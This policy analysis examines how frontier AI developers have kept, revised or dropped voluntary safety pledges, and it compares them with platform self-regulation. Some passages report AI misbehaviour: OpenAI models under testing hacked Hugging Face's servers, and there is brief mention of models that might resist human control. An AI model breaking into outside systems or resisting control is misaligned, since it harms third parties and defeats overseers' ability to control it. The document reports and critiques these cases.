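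The next summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, produced a firmer text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the 16 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Mistral AI in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025.

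Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risk below that level. This commitment could cost a company more than any other in the pledges, because a frontier model is expensive to train and earns nothing if withheld.

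Most of the large developers published a framework. xAI brought only a draft to Paris, said it would finish within three months and took about six. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but checking whether a company follows it is much harder, because each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

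The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Thirteen independent experts drew up a code of practice that shows providers how to comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories to that chapter must write a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model.

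The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It considered the copyright rules in particular an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025).

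Both companies remained bound by the law after declining. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that stays outside the code has to "demonstrate compliance through other means". Signatories gain more trust from the regulator, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta evidently valued its freedom to choose how to comply more than those benefits. Its refusal was at least clear, because customers can see that Meta is not on the Commission's list.

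### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic publishes the most complete record of any company of changes to its safety policy, which also makes it the easiest to criticise. It released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarises the original commitment as "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

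| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer interval between full rounds of testing |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard for model weights |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | End of the promise to pause; new roadmap and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The company's trust may request outside reviews |
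| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

With version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed four lapses from the policy's first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and outsiders would not have noticed most of them. In response to the late tests, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made them worse. That may well be true, but the company had still relaxed a requirement after missing it.

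In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of people its ASL-3 protections were meant to stop from stealing model weights. Previously, the only insiders the protections did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. A revised footnote extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic may have narrowed the standard because it could not otherwise have met it in time, though it has not said so.

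Anthropic did keep its main promise when it released Claude Opus 4. Because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons, it added software that screens questions and answers for dangerous material. Screening uses computing power and sometimes blocks legitimate requests, so customers notice its effects. This is probably the clearest case of a frontier developer bearing a commercial cost because its own policy required it.

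### The end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if its models reached a new level of danger before its safeguards were ready. The new version turns many of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and says that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

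Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

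Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not. One defence of Anthropic is that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also notes that the company did not lower any protection already in place.

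The criticism is still largely fair. A promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and stopping hurts most when competitors are close behind. Anthropic's argument would therefore excuse a company from the promise in almost every situation where the promise would make a difference. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". But it announced the cutback openly, published its reasons and recorded the changes. Its point about the least careful developer is also serious, and critics who want a company to stop alone need to explain why the others would not overtake it.

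Version 3.0 replaces the old promise with commitments that depend on competitors. The first three rows of the table paraphrase these commitments, and the last row is an inference from what they leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic alone has, or is about to have, a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
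| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row may describe the most likely situation, and it is the one that would put the public in most danger. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic listed that version as current on 2 December.

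### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

The rewrite mattered within nine months. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had reached the policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI itself improves. It based that judgement on its general pace of research and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had done. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document on the company's newest model, dated one day earlier, said the model did not meet the threshold, though "this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole.

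METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had come close to the same view five days before the filing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic had not acknowledged at the time.

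Under the 2025 policy, a finding of this kind would have raised the question of whether to stop, because the company had to have the matching safeguards ready. Version 3.0 instead sets out plans for ambitious security projects, records of all critical development work, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and risk reports that outsiders review. These are substantial tasks, but if the company falls behind on them, it has to explain itself, not stop. Nobody can say whether the old text would have forced a pause in November, because that depended on how good the safeguards were by then.

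### Promises Anthropic kept

Anthropic has met several of its newer promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any clearly more capable model, and it published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It also planned to build, by 1 January 2027, an automated system at least as good as the outside testers it pays at finding ways around its weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on 6 October. Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result itself, though a missed goal would also have been public.

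Anthropic's cooperation with METR was probably harder. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic had not yet concluded that it had such models, so it apparently could have avoided the review. But it gave METR a private version of the report and other internal data, and METR published a conclusion that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed shortly before its public share sale. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could say whether the missing parts mattered.

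Anthropic has since let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes this as a commitment Anthropic made alone, and writes that the company has many times "given up revenue" or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and his essay mainly argues for legislation that would bind his competitors too. That is consistent with the reasons for version 3.0, since Anthropic will accept inspection even if other companies don't, but wants everyone to slow down together.

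### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The first version scored models for four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing any model whose risk remained "critical". The April 2025 version stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with political manipulation through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse.

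A clause in the same version lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Those conditions make the clause much narrower than a right to copy the least careful company. However, OpenAI decides whether they are met, and it would be deciding just after a competitor had released a product.

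OpenAI has also left gaps in its reporting. It made its research tool Deep Research available to paying users in early February 2025 but published the safety report about three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. This may have been technically correct, but it meant that OpenAI decided both what to publish and which models the duty covered. More serious doubts arose in September 2026, when, as Basu noted, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

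Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has expanded its safety policy but also made it more conditional. It first published the policy, called the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. In the February 2025 version, it presented its safeguards partly as recommendations for the industry and said that whether Google adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. Anthropic took a similar position a year later and was criticized far more, presumably because it had promised more. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list, and extended its work on models that might resist human control.

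Google's best-known lapse was publishing the first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it publishes full documentation when a model becomes generally available. But users already had access to the model's capabilities, so calling the release experimental did little to reduce the risk. The delay was at most a minor breach, but publishing a safety report is a smaller burden than withholding a model, and two of the leading companies did not always do it on time.

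### Laws behind the pledges in December 2026

Some of what companies once promised is now required by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may change it, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about how they comply. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

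SB 53 largely lets each developer decide what its safety framework contains, so a developer can avoid breaking a demanding promise by writing a modest one. It is also unclear how far the law covers existing pledges. Anthropic states that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks", so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically violate the framework that California enforces.

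Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Until then, the audits promised in the White House accord will remain voluntary.

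In Europe, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta and xAI, which did not sign the full code, face the same penalties as the companies that did. As of December 2026, the Commission has had its enforcement power for only four months, so there has been little time for a record to build up under the code.

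The US has no equivalent federal law. An executive order of June 2026 set up a pre-release review of frontier models, which Fortune (2026) described as a voluntary collaboration with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

The government used much stronger powers in the same month. On 12 June the Commerce Department invoked export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis published in October called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. A developer may decline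 the review, but it has to consider what else the government might do. The Anthropic withdrawal, the only case of an American authority taking frontier models off the market, had nothing to do with a broken pledge, since export controls apply whatever a company has promised.

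## What the platform record implies for AI pledges

The platform cases are a guide to AI pledges only where AI developers face similar incentives. The incentives are similar when a company decides how much to report, or whether to drop a promise before an auditor checks it. They are much less similar when it decides whether to withhold a new model, because no platform promised anything that expensive.

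### Where the two situations match

The platform and AI industries each have few large companies. Four companies made the 2025 cuts to EU code commitments, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that about five to eight developers fall under California's SB 53. In a group this small, one company's retreat can change what the others feel obliged to do. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, GovAI worried that other developers would use this as an excuse to weaken their own policies, since many had copied Anthropic's.

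AI developers also mostly assess themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their safety frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. Platforms were in the same position under the EU disinformation code until 2025.

TikTok made its fact-checking measures conditional on what similar services did, and Anthropic and OpenAI have likewise made some of their safeguards conditional on what other developers do. TikTok kept its promise after Google abandoned the same one, but TikTok did not lose customers by working with fact-checkers, whereas an AI developer may well lose some if it delays a model while its rivals carry on.

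The threat of law behind AI pledges matches the platform record less closely. Europe and California already have AI laws, so pledges there are more like the EU code in 2025 than in 2018. In Washington, some of the pressure has been against regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank analysis, describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

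### Where they differ

Keeping a promise can cost an AI developer far more than it cost a platform. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $55 million a day. Losing 2% of one day's revenue to a delay would cost Anthropic more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. Promises to withhold a model will probably be much harder to keep than promises to publish reports.

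Harms from AI are also harder to count. Researchers could sample millions of posts and estimate how many were false, but nobody can do this for catastrophes. SB 53 covers events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and several years without one could reflect good safeguards or good luck. Observers therefore have to examine the safeguards directly or study near misses. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing. That delay is better evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than months without an incident would be.

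Some developers fear the risks they have promised to control. That fear gives them a reason of their own to keep the promise, but it can also justify breaking it. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would leave AI development to less careful companies. No platform in these cases claimed that it had to leave false posts up to stop a worse platform from growing.

Free-speech objections mostly do not apply to AI pledges, because testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon does not suppress anyone's opinion. AI developers should therefore face fewer accusations of censorship than platforms did. The main exception is political persuasion. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI cover large-scale manipulation, and limits on how a chatbot may discuss politics would probably draw the same objections.

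### Five features worth having

The platform record bears on five features a pledge can have. For each feature, the table gives one AI pledge that has it, at least in part, and one that lacks it.

| Feature | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement by outsiders | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Public reasons for declining a promise | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | White House commitments of 2023 |
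| Notice before leaving | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | xAI's safety framework |
| Shared tools useful to members | Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement | Seoul commitments |
| A law that applies to those who leave | EU code for general-purpose AI | White House accord of 2026 |

The EU hate-speech code provides the best evidence for measurement by outsiders, because outside organisations ran the test. The Christchurch Call is a warning about access, because its advisers withheld their reports on governments after some of those governments threatened to stop dealing with them. Outside reviewers therefore need both access and the freedom to publish what they find.

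Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), another organisation checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but the check does not cover results. Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports may publish criticism as long as they do not reveal confidential information. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), G42 has also promised to commission compliance reviews.

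OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remained in the 2025 version. The lack of an outside judge mattered in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive way to measure that ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but it interpreted the rule, designed the test and decided that the model had passed.

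The EU disinformation code required companies to explain publicly why they declined a commitment, which is how outsiders learned that LinkedIn was worried about auditors. The requirement doesn't always produce an informative answer, since Google gave a stock phrase.

Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do alongside what it thinks the whole industry should do, and explains why it will not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. For models that could help create new biological weapons, for example, it recommends security roughly good enough to stop a state from stealing the model, but commits Anthropic only to protections at least as strong as its current ones. The 2023 White House commitments included no such explanations. Every company accepted the same eight promises, so readers could not tell which ones a signatory considered irrelevant.

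**Notice before leaving.** The evidence for this feature is the weakest. Twitter had to notify the EU code's Task-force, yet the public learned of its exit from a commissioner's tweet. No company in these cases is known to have stayed because it had to give notice. Notice can still give outsiders time to record what is about to disappear. If researchers had known early enough that Twitter was leaving, they could have planned to keep measuring it.

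OpenAI says it would publicly acknowledge any decision to relax its requirements because of a rival. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy "prior to or on" the day it takes effect, which may mean no warning. xAI did not explain publicly what changed in any of its four revisions.

A notice is also of little use if it leaves out the changes that matter. Zhu compared successive versions of safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of the revisions. In the eight revisions that came with an account, companies didn't mention 30% of material changes. For another 34%, they named the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Across all revisions, with or without an account, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

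These percentages are less certain than they look because Zhu used AI models for much of the coding and decided the disputed cases alone. The models' codings often differed on whether a change was fully or only partly announced. They were much more consistent on which changes an account had omitted, so the 30% is more reliable than the combined 64%. Zhu's remedy is to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic often publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it did not for version 3.0, its largest revision.

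**Shared tools useful to members.** Almost all GIFCT members stayed when it introduced compulsory dues, though perhaps not because of its shared database. The closest AI equivalent belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to its *FMF Information Sharing*, members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards). A developer that leaves could lose early warning of attacks on its own products. A company would lose no comparable tool by abandoning the Seoul commitments.

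Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks, but not how many they shared or what members did with them. The forum also plans to try sharing with companies that aren't members. That would probably make AI models safer, but would give those companies less reason to join. GIFCT, by contrast, limited its database to members.

**A law that applies to those who leave** has the clearest support of the five features. X could leave the EU code, but it was still subject to the DSA and was fined under it. The EU's AI Act likewise covers Meta, which refused to sign the code for general-purpose AI. A developer that left the White House accord would still be subject to state and European law, but no federal law would require it to keep the accord's promise to hire auditors.

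### Whether pledges delay law

Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, compares AI companies' assurances with those that internet and social media companies gave earlier. Griffin worries that politicians accept a promise in place of a law until the industry has become too powerful to regulate. Griffin is a vice president of Mozilla, which signed the first EU disinformation code. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* makes the related argument that companies can break voluntary policies "without serious repercussions" and that campaigning for more of them brings diminishing returns.

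The platform record gives this view some support. In 2018 the Commission explicitly let companies regulate themselves first, and the EU adopted the DSA four years later, but nobody knows whether it would have acted sooner without the code. California's governor signed SB 53 a little over two years after the first White House pledges, which is not slow for a new technology. A change of government explains the absence of a federal law at least as much as the pledges do.

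Companies can also make promises and lobby against laws at the same time. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then in August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, said the law should go further, according to Fortune (2026). An expert told the magazine that tougher rules might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

### Whether pledges prepare law

The opposing view is that lawmakers need to see a practice work before they require it. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, calls a voluntary trial "crucial" to later legislation. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, use aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry bodies can improve safety. The nuclear example is less voluntary than it sounds, because the industry's safety institute could pass its findings to a regulator.

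Good evidence from AI supports this view. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and others already followed.

The same evidence suggests a different danger, that existing practice limits what a law can demand. CSIS found that bills close to existing industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. Legislators in California and New York removed a duty to use outside evaluators from their bills before passing them. Illinois kept that duty, so industry practice is not an absolute limit. Pledges have probably done more to shape AI laws than to delay them, so a weak pledge may lead to a weak law.

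### Whether binding pledges makes companies promise less

Gallagher thinks this has already happened. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. This is the most worrying of the three arguments because the platforms' cuts before their first audits are a close parallel.

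Anthropic said in its announcement that the law would ensure that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later, it openly abandoned its promise to pause. The law had not made that promise any harder to drop, because it was in the voluntary document.

However, legal duties can also lead companies to make additional promises. OpenAI (2026) says its compliance document covers harmful manipulation, a subject close to the persuasion risks that its voluntary framework stopped tracking in 2025. A burdensome promise can also create pressure without any law. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

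*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes lighter penalties for companies that find their own violations through audits, report them promptly and correct them. The American pollution data are discouraging, since factories in states that offered this kind of leniency were not significantly more likely to join the audited programme.

Another answer is to set a legal minimum that companies cannot write themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes letting federal agencies turn good industry practice into binding standards. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, replies that AI is changing too fast for officials to define the best standards. That is a good reason to keep technical details flexible, but the platform record strongly supports making some duties mandatory. YouTube could drop its fact-checking promises,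 so a legal minimum would have mattered more there than a stricter audit.

### Signs to watch for

Conditional wording is the easiest sign to spot. Readers should check whether a promise depends on "competitors" or "comparable safeguards", who decides whether the condition is met, and whether the company must announce it. TikTok never said which services its condition covered. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether its own conditions apply.

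Reports may also shrink while the company remains a signatory. LinkedIn's reports lost their figures on fact-checked posts when the company dropped the commitment behind them. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a missing test, a delayed safety report or a longer list of redactions. Anthropic now promises to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, so outsiders can compare the number from one report to the next. Until July 2026 it promised the completely unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance, and it now promises that version to at least 200 employees.

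Revisions that replace a number with a vaguer description deserve particular attention. Google DeepMind once gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of the acceleration that would meet a threshold for AI research. It later replaced this with only "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

Exceptions that appear just as a product is ready are another warning sign. In August 2025 xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

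Outsiders should keep their own copies of every version. Zhu found that companies had replaced nine files without changing the version label, and two of the replacements contained material changes. Anthropic's compliance framework lists the changes between its first four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list against them.
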